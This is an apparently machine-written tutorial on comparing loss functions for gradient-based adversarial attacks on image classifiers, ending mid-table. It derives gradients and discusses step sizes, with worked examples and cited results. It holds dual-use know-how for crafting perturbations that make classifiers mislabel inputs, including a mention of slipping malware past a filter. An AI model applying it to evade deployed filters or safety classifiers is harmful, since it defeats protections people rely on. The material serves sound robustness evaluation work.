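# How to compare loss functions for adversarial attacks on image classifiers

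## What an adversarial attack is and what a comparison measures

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The change can be too small to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, got a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

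Researchers run such attacks mainly to test classifiers. Someone may want a road-sign reader or an image filter to fail, and even when nobody does, a deliberate search finds failures that random testing misses. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

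Most of these attacks are guided by a loss function, a number computed from the classifier's output that measures how close the classifier is to making the mistake. Papers regularly rank the several loss functions in use. Ranking them is difficult because a loss can only be tested as part of a complete attack, and the other parts of the attack also affect the result.

### The classifier and its gradient

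To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a colour image has three. The classifier is a fixed function, with weights that training has already set, and it turns this list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. A further function, softmax, converts the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

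pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C))

where C is the number of classes. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the logits and the probabilities always give the same label.

An attacker with full access to the model can also compute a gradient: for every pixel, how fast the loss would change if that pixel changed a little. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors, which Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, write out as

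∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂x

The second factor contains the effect of each pixel on each logit and depends on the classifier. Only the first factor depends on the loss. So two losses applied to the same image add up the same pixel effects and differ only in how they weight the classes.

### The attack loop

With a gradient in hand, the attacker repeats five steps:

1. Run the image forward through the classifier and compute the loss from its output.
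2. Run backward through the classifier to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Change the pixels in the direction that improves the loss, by an amount that the step size sets.
4. Clip any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1, and, if the attack has a distance budget, pull the image back inside it.
5. Test the label, then stop or start again.

In a toy example, an image has two pixels, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, and a classifier computes the logits 3a + b for "cat" and a + 2b for "dog". The logits are 2.3 and 1.6, so the label is "cat", with a softmax probability of about 67%. The loss is the cat logit minus the dog logit, which is 2a − b, or 0.7 for this image. The attacker wants to push it below zero, which would change the label to "dog". The gradient of the loss is (2, −1), so the attacker lowers a and raises b. If the update uses only the signs of the gradient and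 a step size of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.4 after one iteration, 0.1 after two and −0.2 after three. The label is then "dog", and the pixels are 0.3 and 0.8, each changed by 0.3. In a real network the gradient varies with the input, so the attacker recomputes it at each iteration.

The fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks, takes a single step of this kind. The basic iterative method repeats it with smaller steps. Most later work builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), which comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Sheatsley and colleagues describe PGD as the basic iterative method with a random shift of the image before the first step.

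### Two goals and two optimisation problems

The toy attack had only one possible wrong label, but with more than two classes the attacker has to specify which mistakes count. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier outputs any label other than the true class y, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it outputs one chosen class t. In some applications, only one direction of error matters. In malware filtering, for example, it matters if a malicious program passes as harmless, but the reverse error may not matter.

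The choice of target class greatly affects the size of the perturbation an attack needs. Carlini and Wagner ran one attack with one loss on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and picked the target in three ways. The average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 1.94 when they kept the easiest wrong class for each image, 3.47 with a random wrong class, and 6.03 with the hardest. So results for a loss tested on random targets are not comparable with results for one tested on the easiest targets. An attacker may also aim at particular classes just to guide the search and accept any misclassification that results, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows.

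A separate choice concerns the size of the perturbation, written δ. A fixed-budget attack takes the largest allowed distance ε as given and looks for the worst outcome within it:

minimise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and all pixels between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation under the chosen measure (in the toy case, the largest change to any pixel), and L is low when the classifier is wrong. Many papers flip the sign and maximise. PGD and the fast gradient sign method belong here. A minimum-norm attack has no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

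minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and all pixels between 0 and 1

Gradient descent cannot solve the second problem directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore use a loss instead. Carlini and Wagner minimise the distance plus a constant c times a loss that reaches zero exactly when the image takes the target label, and they search for a good c separately. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) instead adjusts a budget, shrinking it by a small factor whenever the current image is misclassified and enlarging it otherwise. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) sets out the algorithm line by line.

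The fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems correspond to two definitions of robustness given by Carlini and colleagues. The first is the average over images of the worst loss within a budget, and the second is the average (or median) over images of the smallest harmful distance. The loss also plays a different role in each attack. A fixed-budget attack optimises the loss directly, while a minimum-norm attack uses it only to move the image across the decision boundary and keep it there as something else reduces the distance. There is no strong reason to expect the same loss to be best in both roles.

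### An attack is a bundle

The loop has at least six parts that an attacker can change separately.

| Part | What it settles | Common options |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | which number the gradient belongs to | cross-entropy, margin, DLR (a rescaled margin) |
| Update rule | how the gradient becomes a change to the image | raw, rescaled to a fixed length, signs only |
| Step size | how far each update moves | constant, or shrinking during the run |
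| Starting point | where the loop begins | the original image, or a random point near it |
| Projection | how the image stays valid and within budget | clipping, or a change of variables |
| Stopping rule | when the run ends and which image it returns | first wrong label, or best image found before a cap |

Sheatsley and colleagues split eight known attacks into components in much this way and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these on seven datasets. Whether a given component helped depended on the data, on whether the model had been through adversarial training (training on attacked images), on how they measured cost, and on which other components it was combined with.

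Carlini and Wagner's experiments contain a clean example of that last point. Two of their losses use the same formula, the best other class minus the target class. One applies it to the softmax probabilities and the other to the logits. They also varied how the attack keeps pixels valid. With a change of variables, which writes each pixel as a smooth function that cannot leave the range, the probability version had the smaller average distance for random targets, 3.22 against 3.47. With plain clipping after each step, it had by far the larger, 15.06 against 3.41. The losses and the images were the same, and the order by distance reversed. (The probability version also failed on many images under both methods.)

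To support a claim about a loss, a comparison must therefore either hold the rest of the attack fixed or tune it with equal effort for each loss. Holding it fixed is simpler, but the fixed settings may happen to suit one of the losses. Equal tuning removes that advantage but takes more computation. Mura and colleagues took the second approach with the FMN attack, combining three losses with several optimisers and step-size schedules to make twelve configurations and giving each one 32 tuning trials on each model. On nine robust models for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, configurations with the DLR loss mostly did best, but often by very little. On one model, under the same optimiser and schedule, the margin loss reached a median distance of 0.051720 and DLR 0.051725, a difference of one part in ten thousand in the margin loss's favour. On another, DLR beat cross-entropy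 by 0.4%. These pairs come from a list of the three best configurations per model, so they are closer than a typical pair would be.

Default settings show a much larger difference. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores each attack by how close it comes to the best distances any tested attack found. It ran two programs for the same attack against ImageNet models. The program that used DLR by default scored 95.9%, and the one that used cross-entropy scored 36.2%. This comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the loss, because the two programs may also differ in other ways.

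### What a run returns

Each run on an image shows whether the attack succeeded, at what distance, and after how many iterations. Two attacks can rank differently on these three measures. In a hypothetical example, attack A takes large steps and attack B takes small ones. Both run on the same four images, with a cap of 100 iterations per image.

| Image | A: distance | A: iterations | B: distance | B: iterations |
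|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.03 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.04 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 9 | none found | over 100 |

A succeeds on all four images and needs 6 iterations on average. B fails on one and is several times slower, but where it succeeds its average distance is 0.04, against 0.10 for A. So A looks better in a paper that reports success or speed, and B looks better in one that reports distance. The success ranking also depends on how much distance is allowed. Within a distance budget of 0.05, B succeeds on three images and A on none.

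Carlini and Wagner's pair of losses is a real example. One had a lower average distance than the logit version (3.22 against 3.47), but its success rate was 44%, against 100%. The average covers only successful runs, which are probably those on the easier images. Judged by distance alone, this loss even seems to do better as the task gets harder. As the targets went from easiest to random to hardest, its average distance fell from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93, while its success rate fell from 80% to 44% to 18%.

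### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

This matters beyond attack design because researchers also use attacks to measure defences. When an attack finds a misclassified image at some distance from the original, the smallest harmful perturbation is no larger than that distance, but it can easily be smaller. In the toy case, the attack stopped at 0.3. Moving both pixels by t in the same directions makes the loss 0.7 − 3t, which drops below zero just past t = 0.233, so the attack overshot because it moved in steps of 0.1. Anyone relying on its recorded distance would wrongly count the image as safe at a budget of 0.25.

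In general, if d(x) is the distance an attack reports for image x and δ* the smallest perturbation that changes the label, then

d(x) ≥ ‖δ*‖ₚ

and robust accuracy computed from d(x) can only be too high, never too low. An attack that finds nothing gives no bound at all. Mura and colleagues compare this to searching for bugs in software, where an empty search does not prove the program correct.

For very small networks, it is possible to measure how loose the bound is. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a formal verification program to compute the true minimum on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, starting from the Carlini-Wagner attack's results for ten images with nine targets each. With distance defined as the largest change to any pixel, the program finished on 38 of the 90 cases. On those, the attack's average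 distance was 0.042 and the average proven minimum was 0.038, with an average reduction per case of about 12%. In many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, because gradient descent had initially moved away from it and ended at a worse solution. This is a respectable result for a strong attack on an easy network, but it provides little evidence about large networks, where exact verification of this kind was out of reach.

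A weak attack can make a vulnerable classifier look almost fully robust. Defensive distillation, a retraining method meant to protect classifiers, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the adversarial examples still existed and the older attacks had failed to find them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) described new attacks on thirteen published defences, and in most cases the first steps were to construct a better loss and choose how to minimise it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still lists too few iterations, unsuitable step sizes and the wrong loss among the ways to make a defence look stronger than it is.

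Because each distance is an upper bound, if two attacks obey the same rules and both succeed on an image, the smaller distance is closer to the true minimum, whichever loss produced it. Someone who only wants to test a defence can run several attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image, which is how Scionis and colleagues build their estimates. This doesn't require knowing which loss is best. That matters when there is computing time for only one attack, or when the question is about the losses themselves, and the comparison then has to account for the other five parts of the bundle.

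## The loss functions and the gradients they produce

A loss affects an attack's gradient only through the weight it gives to each class. These weights have short formulas, so we can work out without experiments where two losses must behave alike and where they can differ.

### Four formulas

The true class is y, the target class of a targeted attack is t, and π₁, π₂, π₃, … are the classes ordered from highest logit to lowest. Every loss in the table is written as a quantity that the attack increases.

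| Loss | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | log p_t |
| Logit | −z_y | z_t |
| Margin | max(i≠y) zᵢ − z_y | z_t − max(i≠t) zᵢ, with a ceiling at κ |
| DLR | −(z_y − max(i≠y) zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃) | −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2) |

Cross-entropy, −log p_y, is the loss that classifiers are usually trained to minimize, and an untargeted attack increases it. The logit loss is the simplest of the four. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared it with cross-entropy and the margin loss in targeted attacks.

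The constant κ in the targeted margin loss sets how far the target's logit must exceed the highest other logit before the loss stops changing. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks, so the gradient disappears as soon as the two logits are equal. A larger κ gives an image that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. At κ = 20, the value that Ozbulak and colleagues used, the gradient continues until the target is about 485 million times (e²⁰) as probable as the next most likely class. The effect of κ also depends on the scale of the logits. If a classifier's logits were all ten times larger, κ = 20 would be only as hard to reach as κ = 2 was before.

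*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the DLR loss to remove this dependence on scale. DLR divides the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, so a common factor cancels. It therefore needs at least three classes. The second-highest logit wouldn't work in place of the third, because the divisor would equal the margin in size whenever the classifier is right. The ratio would then be −1 for every correctly classified image and would have no gradient.

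The targeted DLR loss would have a similar problem if it divided by z_π₁ − z_π₃. With the true class ranked first and the target third, the loss would be −1 whatever the image. Replacing z_π₃ with the average of the third and fourth logits avoids this, but requires at least four classes. The targeted loss also compares the target only with the true class, so a positive value guarantees that the image is misclassified, but not that it is classified as the target. For example, with logits (1, 2, 3, 0), where the first class is true and the second is the target, the loss is positive although the classifier predicts the third class.

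Here ∇zᵢ is the gradient of logit i with respect to the input pixels, and k is the class other than y (or other than t, if the attack is targeted) with the highest logit. In the last row, D is the denominator of the loss and v is the negative of the loss.

| Loss | Untargeted gradient | Targeted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Σ(i≠y) pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y) | Σ(i≠t) pᵢ (∇z_t − ∇zᵢ) |
| Logit | −∇z_y | ∇z_t |
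| Margin | ∇z_k − ∇z_y | ∇z_t − ∇z_k, then 0 once the lead reaches κ |
| DLR | [(∇z_k − ∇z_y) + v(∇z_π₁ − ∇z_π₃)] / D | [(∇z_t − ∇z_y) + v(∇z_π₁ − ½∇z_π₃ − ½∇z_π₄)] / D |

### The gradients for one image

Suppose a classifier gives an image the logits (5, 3, 0) and the first class is the true one. The softmax probabilities are then 0.8756, 0.1185 and 0.0059. The next table lists the gradients of the untargeted losses with respect to the logits, first at these values and then at 10 times these values.

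| Loss | Value at (5, 3, 0) | Gradient at (5, 3, 0) | Gradient at (50, 30, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.133 | (−0.1244, 0.1185, 0.0059) | about (−2 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 0) |
| Logit | −5 | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Margin | −2 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| DLR | −0.4 | (−0.12, 0.20, −0.08) | (−0.012, 0.020, −0.008) |

Scaling up the last layer of a trained network can multiply every logit by 10 without changing any label. This also multiplies the pixel effects by 10, so the image gradient becomes ten times longer for the margin and logit losses. For DLR, the loss stays at −0.4 and the image gradient doesn't change, because the gradient with respect to the logits shrinks by the same factor of ten. For cross-entropy, the image gradient becomes about six million times weaker. An attack that adds a fixed multiple of the raw gradient would therefore take steps ten times longer with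 the margin loss and barely move with cross-entropy. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient is unaffected by its length, unless the computer rounds the numbers to zero.

As its third entry shows, DLR also rises when the third logit falls. Lowering that logit from 0 to −5 moves DLR from −0.4 to −0.2, which looks like half the distance to success, but the true class still leads by 2. An attack can therefore work partly on lowering the third logit instead of closing that gap, though Croce and Hein's results suggest that this rarely does much harm. In 2020 they ran Auto-PGD, their version of PGD with a self-adjusting step size, on 43 defended models, with a limit on the largest change to any pixel. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% under cross-entropy, 49.46% under the margin loss and 48.53% under DLR, where lower means a stronger attack. On individual models, the margin loss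 was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. When they limited the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, the losses hardly differed. Mura and colleagues' 2024 tuning experiments also mostly favoured DLR.

The logit loss also differs from the others in that its gradient entries don't add up to zero, so an attack can improve the loss by raising all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the label. This happens with the two-pixel classifier of the previous section, whose logits are 3a + b for "cat" and a + 2b for "dog". To raise the dog logit, the attack increases a and b in the ratio 1 to 2. Each step raises the cat logit by the same amount, so the cat's lead stays at 0.7. With sign updates, the lead grows to 0.8 after one step. An attack using the margin loss succeeded on the same image in three steps. The two-pixel case is extreme, because a photograph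 gives an attack many more directions that raise one logit and not the others.

### Where cross-entropy is strong

Cross-entropy is the only one of the four losses whose strength depends on how confident the classifier is. Ozbulak and colleagues describe this for targeted attacks in a theorem that divides the images an attack passes through into three regions:

- **D1:** the classifier gives at least 0.9 probability to some class r other than the target. The gradient is approximately ∇z_t − ∇z_r, so each step raises the target and lowers the current class at full strength.
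- **D2:** no class reaches 0.9. The gradient is a weighted sum of the differences ∇z_t − ∇zᵢ, and the weights add up to less than 1.
- **D3:** the target has at least 0.9. The gradient is approximately zero.

A targeted attack normally starts in region D1 and ends in the target region, D3. The paper illustrates the theorem on a small network with 50 hidden neurons that separates two rings of points. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes in D3, while the logit gradient exists everywhere but is shorter than the cross-entropy gradient in D1. The paper concludes that cross-entropy is fast at the start but cannot produce very confident adversarial examples, because no gradient is left to raise the confidence further.

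The proof contains an exact formula that is simpler than the theorem. It is the targeted entry for cross-entropy in the table of gradients, and its weights add up to 1 − p_t in all three regions. "Full" and "zero" are therefore approximations, each of which can be off by a tenth at the edge of its region. The slowdown that the paper attributes to D2 depends on the target's probability, not on the region itself. For example, with probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the third class as target, the image lies in D2 but the weights still add up to 0.99.

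The theorem does not support the paper's claim that cross-entropy's early speed is one reason why the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the margin loss, is slow. In D1, the highest-scoring class other than the target is r, so the margin gradient is also ∇z_t − ∇z_r. Cross-entropy therefore has no advantage there over the margin loss, only over the logit loss, which does nothing to lower z_r.

In an untargeted attack, the weights add up to 1 − p_y. Unlike in a targeted attack, they start small and grow as p_y falls, because p_y is usually close to 1 when the attack begins. The table shows an image moving from the true class to one other class.

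| Probability of true class | Probability of other class | Cross-entropy weight, untargeted | Cross-entropy weight, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The margin weight is 1 in every row of this table, provided that a targeted attack sets κ above 6.9, the lead that corresponds to a probability of 0.999. So the cross-entropy gradient is weakest at the start of an untargeted attack and grows as the attack succeeds. Ozbulak and colleagues ran only targeted attacks, which began with the gradient at nearly full strength. Their measurements of cross-entropy's speed should not be expected to hold for untargeted attacks.

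An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the classifier outputs can still use the targeted gradient by choosing the runner-up class as the target. For the logits (5, 3, 0), this gives (−0.876, 0.881, −0.006), which is about seven times as long as the untargeted gradient and points in almost the same direction. With the logits multiplied by 10, the targeted gradient is (−1, 1, 0) to eight decimal places, while the untargeted gradient is nearly zero.

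The exact formula also casts doubt on an older explanation of why cross-entropy produces larger distances than the margin loss. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in targeted attacks on MNIST. With a change of variables and random targets, cross-entropy succeeded on every image but needed an average distance of 4.35, against 3.47 for the margin loss. They argued that the gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original image, about 2⁻²⁰, and around 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single constant c can balance it against the distance. The gradient of the probability p_t does behave this way. For the logits (5, 3, 0) with the third class as target, it is (−0.005, −0.001, 0.006). Taking the logarithm divides this gradient by p_t, which gives (−0.876, −0.118, 0.994). The argument fits another of their seven losses, 0.5 − p_t, which failed on 45% of the random targets.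 It also plausibly explains the failures of the margin between probabilities, which is nearly flat around a confidently classified image too. For cross-entropy, the argument is hard to reconcile with the formula, and the cause of the larger distances remains open.

### Two classes, and more than two

With only two classes, the probability of the wrong class o is 1 − p_y, and the untargeted cross-entropy gradient has a single term:

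∇(−log p_y) = (1 − p_y)(∇z_o − ∇z_y)

The bracket is the margin gradient, so the two gradients are parallel at every image, and cross-entropy's is shorter by the factor 1 − p_y. If m is the margin z_o − z_y, cross-entropy equals log(1 + eᵐ), which rises whenever m rises. Both losses therefore rank all images in the same order and reach their maximum at the same image.

So in a single update, the two losses can differ only in step length. If the attack keeps only the signs of the gradient, or rescales it to a fixed length, both losses produce the same sequence of images from the same start, apart from rounding. If a paper reports that one of them is better on a two-class problem under such an update, the difference is due to a bug or noise.

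The losses produce different steps when the attack uses raw gradients. In the cat-and-dog example, the margin gradient stays at (−2, 1), while the cross-entropy gradient starts at (−0.66, 0.33) and grows. With a multiplier of 0.1, the cat's lead changes as follows.

| Iteration | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | – | 0.14 |
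| 4 | – | −0.09 |

The margin loss takes two iterations, while cross-entropy takes four. The margin loss also overshoots further, so its perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for cross-entropy. Both losses point in the same direction, so these differences are not evidence that either gives a better direction. Doubling or halving the multiplier for only one loss would change the outcome.

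The equivalence can fail when the optimiser uses momentum. Momentum adds up past gradients, and cross-entropy gives the later ones more weight, so on a curved network the sums can point in different directions. The equivalence can also fail when an attack minimises distance plus c times the loss, because the length of the loss gradient affects the balance between the two terms.

With three or more classes, the cross-entropy and margin gradients also differ in direction. The cross-entropy gradient is (1 − p_y) times a weighted average of the margin gradients towards all the wrong classes, where class i has weight pᵢ/(1 − p_y). For the logits (5, 3, 0), the weights are 0.953 and 0.047, and the angle between the two gradients is about 2 degrees. For (5, 3, 3), the weights are equal and the angle is 30 degrees. With 999 equally likely wrong classes, the angle is just under 45 degrees, the upper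 limit. These are angles between changes to the logits. After multiplication by the pixel effects, the angle between the changes to the image can be larger or smaller.

Multiplying the logits by a large number concentrates cross-entropy's weights for the wrong classes on the runner-up. On an overconfident classifier, the cross-entropy gradient is therefore shorter and closer in direction to the margin loss gradient. A weakness of the margin loss is that, when several wrong classes have similarly high logits, its gradient follows only one of them at a time and can switch abruptly between steps, whereas the cross-entropy gradient combines them.

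### When the highest cross-entropy is not a mistake

Blending can make the attack miss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give a counterexample, which Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that went online in 2025, includes as well. Suppose that an attack on a classifier with K classes can reach two images, and that the first class is true. For a small number s, the classifier's probabilities are

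A: (1/K + s, 1/K − s, 1/K, …, 1/K)

B: (0.5 − s, 0.5 + s, 0, …, 0)

Only image B is an adversarial example. With K = 10 and s = 0.01, the true class has probability 0.11 on A and 0.49 on B, so the cross-entropy is 2.21 on A and 0.71 on B. An attack that perfectly maximises cross-entropy therefore returns A and fails, even though B is adversarial. The margin is −0.20 on A and +0.04 on B, so an attack that maximises the margin returns B and succeeds.

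The size of the problem depends on the number of classes, K. A misclassified image gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2, or 0.69. A correctly classified image gives the true class a probability above 1/K, so its cross-entropy is below log K. Between those two values, cross-entropy alone doesn't determine whether the image is misclassified. With two classes the values are equal, as derived above. With ten classes the range runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and with the thousand classes of ImageNet it runs from 0.69 to 6.91.

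The probabilities in the counterexample come from no particular classifier, so it doesn't show whether the situation can arise in a real search. To answer this, Robey and colleagues use a linear classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The attack starts at (0, −1), where the logits are (1, 0, 0) and the first class is correct, and it may move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. In the cross-entropy gradient at that point, the second class's term lowers x₁ and the third class's term raises it. The two classes are equally likely, so these terms cancel and the gradient lies along x₂ alone. The attack moves straight to (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier still predicts the correct class. No other point within the budget has a higher cross-entropy.

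The margin loss picks one of the wrong classes, say the third, and moves diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43). The logits there are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), and the label is wrong. Cross-entropy is 0.92 at this point and 0.97 at the point where the other attack ended, so better optimisation of cross-entropy would not help. The nearest adversarial example is in fact 0.71 away, and the maximum of cross-entropy stays on the correct side until the budget reaches 1. For every budget in between, a perfect cross-entropy attack would certify a vulnerable image as safe. (An imperfect one might do better. From a random starting point it could pass through a misclassified image on its way to the maximum, and an attack that tests the label at every step would notice.)

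Robey and colleagues prove that maximizing the margin finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. If the largest value of zⱼ − z_y over all wrong classes j and all allowed perturbations is above zero, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is below zero, none exists. This holds for any classifier, linear or not. The untargeted DLR loss has the same property because its denominator is positive, so it always has the same sign as the margin. The proof assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, which gradient methods on deep networks are not guaranteed to do.

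Their attack, BETA, applies the idea by running a separate search towards each wrong class and keeping the best result. On a CIFAR-10 network that they trained with PGD, robust accuracy was 46.74% after ten iterations of PGD on cross-entropy and 43.64% after ten iterations of BETA. However, BETA runs ten iterations for each of the nine wrong classes, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of a search nine times larger. Increasing PGD to forty iterations closed less than one percentage point of the gap.

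On nine stronger CIFAR-10 models from 2021 to 2023, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss and the same 30 iterations matched BETA on one model and beat it on the other eight, by at most 0.13 points. With both attacks comparing the true class with one wrong class at a time, the choice between the margin and DLR losses made very little difference.

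A guarantee about one image does not extend to averages over many. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) study ranking classifiers by their average worst-case loss. They allow the distance budget to be shared unequally among images, with the usual fixed budget per image as a special case. Their first theorem is that a loss always ranks classifiers by robust accuracy only if it is classification error itself, up to a positive factor and a constant for each label. Such a loss must have the same value for every correct prediction of a given label, however narrowly or widely the correct class leads, and neither cross-entropy nor the margin meets that condition.

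Their second theorem shows that, for cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, a classifier that fails on nearly every image under attack can have a lower worst-case loss than one that never fails. In an example with two classes and ten images, classifier P is right on all ten images under the strongest attack, by a margin of 0.01 each. Classifier Q is wrong on nine by 0.01 and right on the tenth by 10.

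| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 10% |
| Average margin loss | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.688 | 0.628 |

Q scores better on both losses because one very confident answer outweighs nine narrow mistakes. The theorem is about ranking classifiers, not choosing a loss to attack one, but the same arithmetic applies if P and Q are the results of two attacks on one classifier. The attack with the higher average loss can fool the classifier less often, so a comparison of attacks has to count wrong labels even when the attacks work by increasing a loss. Le and colleagues also looked for such reversals among trained CIFAR-10 networks and found pairs that cross-entropy and classification error rank in opposite orders.

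## Step size: equal multipliers or equal perturbation

The gradients of two losses usually differ in length as well as direction, so anyone comparing the losses has to decide how far each one may move the image in a step. Two options that seem fair are to give every loss the same multiplier or the same amount of change per step. In 2020, Ozbulak and colleagues tried both on one classifier and got different rankings of the losses.

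### One experiment, two rankings

The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard undefended network for ImageNet, and the test used 1,000 validation images. Each attack aimed at a target class and ran for 250 iterations of the update

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α Pₙ)

Here Pₙ is the direction in which the attack pushes the image and α is the multiplier. The four choices of Pₙ were the gradient of cross-entropy, the signs of that gradient, the gradient of the logit loss, and the gradient of the margin loss with κ = 20.

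In the equal-multiplier run, α stayed at 0.0005. In the equal-perturbation run, the attack recomputed α at every step as

α = β / Σ|Pₙ|, with β = 5

so that the absolute changes to all the pixel values added up to 5, whatever the loss. The table gives the mean number of iterations before the prediction changed, with the standard deviation across images.

| Direction | Equal multiplier | Equal perturbation |
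|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 ± 71 | 55 ± 28 |
| Signs of cross-entropy | 80 ± 37 | 116 ± 52 |
| Logit | 134 ± 72 | 80 ± 47 |
| Margin | 126 ± 73 | 95 ± 52 |

The sign version is the fastest under equal multipliers and the slowest under equal perturbation. The margin loss takes on average 8 fewer iterations than the logit loss under equal multipliers, but 15 more under equal perturbation. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each mean is at most 2.3 iterations, so these reversals are unlikely to be due to chance.

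Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that equal multipliers are unsuitable for measuring speed, because the losses produce gradients of very different sizes. They think the sign version seemed fast only because taking signs makes each step much larger. The criticism is sound, because an attacker who finds cross-entropy slow at 0.0005 can simply use 0.005. The equal-multiplier column therefore mostly reflects differences in step length. The multiplier wasn't even equal for the margin loss, because the attack weighted that loss's two logit gradients separately, by amounts the paper does not report.

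Rescaling removes one real difference between the losses. In the equal-multiplier run, the cross-entropy gradient shrank as the attack progressed, as its formula predicts for a targeted attack, so its steps got smaller. Rescaling keeps them the same length. The smaller steps may be an advantage of cross-entropy, but an attacker can shrink the steps on the same schedule with any loss, so it makes more sense to compare the gradient directions and choose the step lengths separately.

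### Signs are an update rule, not a loss

Three of the four directions are raw gradients of different losses. The fourth uses cross-entropy again, with a different update rule. Sorting the results by loss and update rule shows which combinations are missing.

| Loss | Raw, α = 0.0005 | Raw, rescaled | Signs, α = 0.0005 | Signs, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 | 80 | 116 |
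| Logit | 134 | 80 | – | – |
| Margin | 126 | 95 | – | – |

The experiment therefore can't show whether taking the sign of the gradient slows every loss, or whether cross-entropy would still lead if all three losses used signs. A clean study would test each loss both with and without signs.

Even the comparison between raw cross-entropy and the raw margin loss is hard to interpret. When the classifier starts out confident, the two gradients point in almost the same direction, so rescaled attacks should begin with almost the same steps. Yet cross-entropy took 55 iterations on average and the margin loss took 95. Cross-entropy may gain its advantage later, when several of the 1,000 classes compete and it pushes them all down at once. The unreported weights in the margin loss could also explain the gap.

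Croce and Hein came much closer to a full grid in their 2020 tests, which limited the largest change to any pixel. They ran cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR with Auto-PGD (APGD) and with sign steps of three fixed sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. Of the six fixed-step versions, ε/4 with momentum was most often the strongest for each loss. Under that version, average robust accuracy over 43 models was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR.

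Cross-entropy is the weakest loss with both the fixed step and APGD, but the strongest loss depends on the step rule. The margin loss leads DLR by 0.05 percentage points with the fixed step, while DLR leads by 0.93 points with APGD.

### Equal by which measure

The equal-perturbation run equalised the sum of the absolute changes. It could just as well have equalised the Euclidean length of each step or the largest change to any pixel. The choice affects how sign steps compare with raw ones.

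Suppose an image has four pixels and the gradient of the loss is (6, 2, 1, 1). A small step increases the loss by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry.

| Quantity set to 1 | Raw step | Gain | Sign step | Gain |
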